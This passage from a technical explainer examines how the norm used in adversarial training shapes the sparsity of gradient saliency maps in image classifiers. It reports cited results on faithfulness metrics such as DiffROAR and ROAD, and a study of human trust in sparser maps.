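If the L1 penalty fully explains the sparse maps, adding it to ordinary training should produce the same maps. The evidence is mixed. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports an excellent match between L∞ training and an L1 gradient penalty, and between L2 training and an L2 penalty. But that comparison covered accuracy and vulnerability to attack, not gradient maps, and the choice of norm made no difference to the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability.

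The maps fit the prediction less well. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) found that on image data, an L1 gradient penalty did not produce significantly sparser gradients than an L2 penalty. Gong and colleagues also added penalties directly to the training objective, and their example maps remained unstructured. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising such an objective. Another possible reason is that a direct penalty acts only on the gradient at the training image, while an attack also tests the network's response some distance away. The first-order argument correctly predicts the direction of the effect but may not explain all of it.

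### Choosing the attack to shape the map

Gong and colleagues start with a desired structure for the gradient map and design attacks that produce it through training. They let the attacker choose any perturbation δ but subtract a penalty h(δ) from the attacker's gain. To first order, training then adds the largest possible value of g·δ − h(δ) to the loss.

| Restriction on the attacker | Penalty on the gradient | Intended map |
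|---|---|---|
| Every entry changes by at most ε | L1 norm | few entries |
| Every patch changes by at most ε in L2 | sum of the patches' L2 norms | few patches |
| Changes up to ε₁ are free, and larger ones have a quadratic cost | L1 norm plus squared L2 norm | few entries, more stable |
| Changes have a quadratic cost that varies by location | squared L2 norm, weighted by location | larger values in chosen places |

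The third row can be checked for a single entry. Suppose a change of size d > ε₁ incurs a penalty of (d − ε₁)²/(4ε₂), and smaller changes incur none. If g is the gradient at that entry, the attacker's best choice is d = ε₁ + 2ε₂|g|, which gives a net gain of ε₁|g| + ε₂g². Summing this gain over all entries gives an elastic-net penalty on the gradient.

They used the fourth row to make saliency maps match human attention in CUB-GHA, a set of bird photographs with records of where experts looked while identifying the species. The training penalised the gradient where the experts paid little attention, and reversed the perturbation where they paid the most, to encourage larger gradients there. At the strongest setting, the overlap between the top 5% of the saliency map and the top 5% of the gaze map rose from 33.42% to 50.62%, and the overlap for the top 10% rose from 41.81% to 52.60%. Accuracy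 fell from 67.58% to 64.99%.

The maps are still ordinary gradients, so they show what the retrained network is sensitive to. But the training encouraged their agreement with the experts, so that agreement doesn't show how the original network recognised birds.

### What L1 training should do

By the same derivation, training against L1 attacks should have the opposite effect. Without the box constraint, the attacker spends the whole budget on the entry with the largest gradient, so the penalty is ε‖g‖∞. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derives this penalty and calls it "not very appealing" because it acts on only one direction of the gradient. The penalty reduces the largest entries but does not penalise increases in the smaller ones, which favours spreading sensitivity over many pixels, like the equal weights in the last row of the linear example.

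This is an inference that none of these experiments tests. Lunk and colleagues trained against L∞ and L2 attacks but not L1, and Chalasani and colleagues used only L∞. The first-order argument is also less reliable for L1, because L1 attacks make large changes to individual entries. Because of the box constraint, an attack at the usual CIFAR-10 budget has to change at least a dozen entries, so training would penalise a group of the largest gradient entries rather than only the largest.

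Duhme and colleagues found that near-L1 attacks altered almost the whole image after training with p between 1 and 2. This is at least compatible with the prediction, since concentrating an L1 attack on a few entries gains little if many entries have similar gradients. But they counted changed pixels, and that count also depends on the budget and the solver. Computing the Hoyer measure for the gradients of a network such as Croce and Hein's L1-trained ResNet-18 would test the prediction directly.

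### Sparse maps and faithful maps

A sparse importance map can therefore result from the norm used in training. It may show that the network is sensitive to few pixels, but its sparsity doesn't show that those pixels support the network's answer. In the hummingbird example, L∞ training also made the maps for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" sparser, although the picture contains neither.

Gong and colleagues compared the sparsity of gradient maps with their scores on DiffROAR, which tests whether a map ranks useful pixels highly. DiffROAR compares how well labels can be predicted from the images after removing the lowest-rated pixels with how well they can be predicted after removing the highest-rated ones. A higher score is better. The table gives some of their results on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

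| Training | Gini | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.5% | 1.81% | 89.0% |
| L∞ limit, ε = 0.01 | 56.7% | 2.95% | 90.5% |
| L∞ limit, ε = 0.05 | 62.0% | 2.12% | 84.1% |
| L∞ limit, ε = 0.10 | 65.5% | 1.97% | 78.9% |
| Patch limit, ε = 1.00 | 52.7% | 0.40% | 83.8% |

A little L∞ training made the maps sparser and raised their DiffROAR score. More of it made the maps sparser still but lost most of the gain in DiffROAR, perhaps partly because the classifier got worse. Training with the patch limit also gave sparser maps than ordinary training, but their DiffROAR score was less than a quarter as high.

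*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) uses ROAD, a deletion test that measures how quickly accuracy falls. The table shows ROAD scores for plain gradient maps before and after L∞ training. Higher scores mean more faithful maps.

| Dataset | Gini, before | Gini, after | ROAD, before | ROAD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
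| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Imagenette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The largest rise in sparsity came with a slight fall in faithfulness. Integrated gradients did better. Their ROAD score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on Imagenette, but fell from 0.32 to 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST. These comparisons are imperfect because two networks can respond differently to missing pixels regardless of their maps. On all three datasets, L∞ training also made the maps change more relative to changes in the network's logits, so they were less stable in that respect.

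People nevertheless preferred the sparser maps. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students with computer vision experience plain gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. On a five-point scale, the students' average trust in the classification was 2.02 for the ordinary networks and 3.08 for the L∞-trained ones. But the ordinary networks were about ten percentage points more accurate on unaltered images from both datasets.
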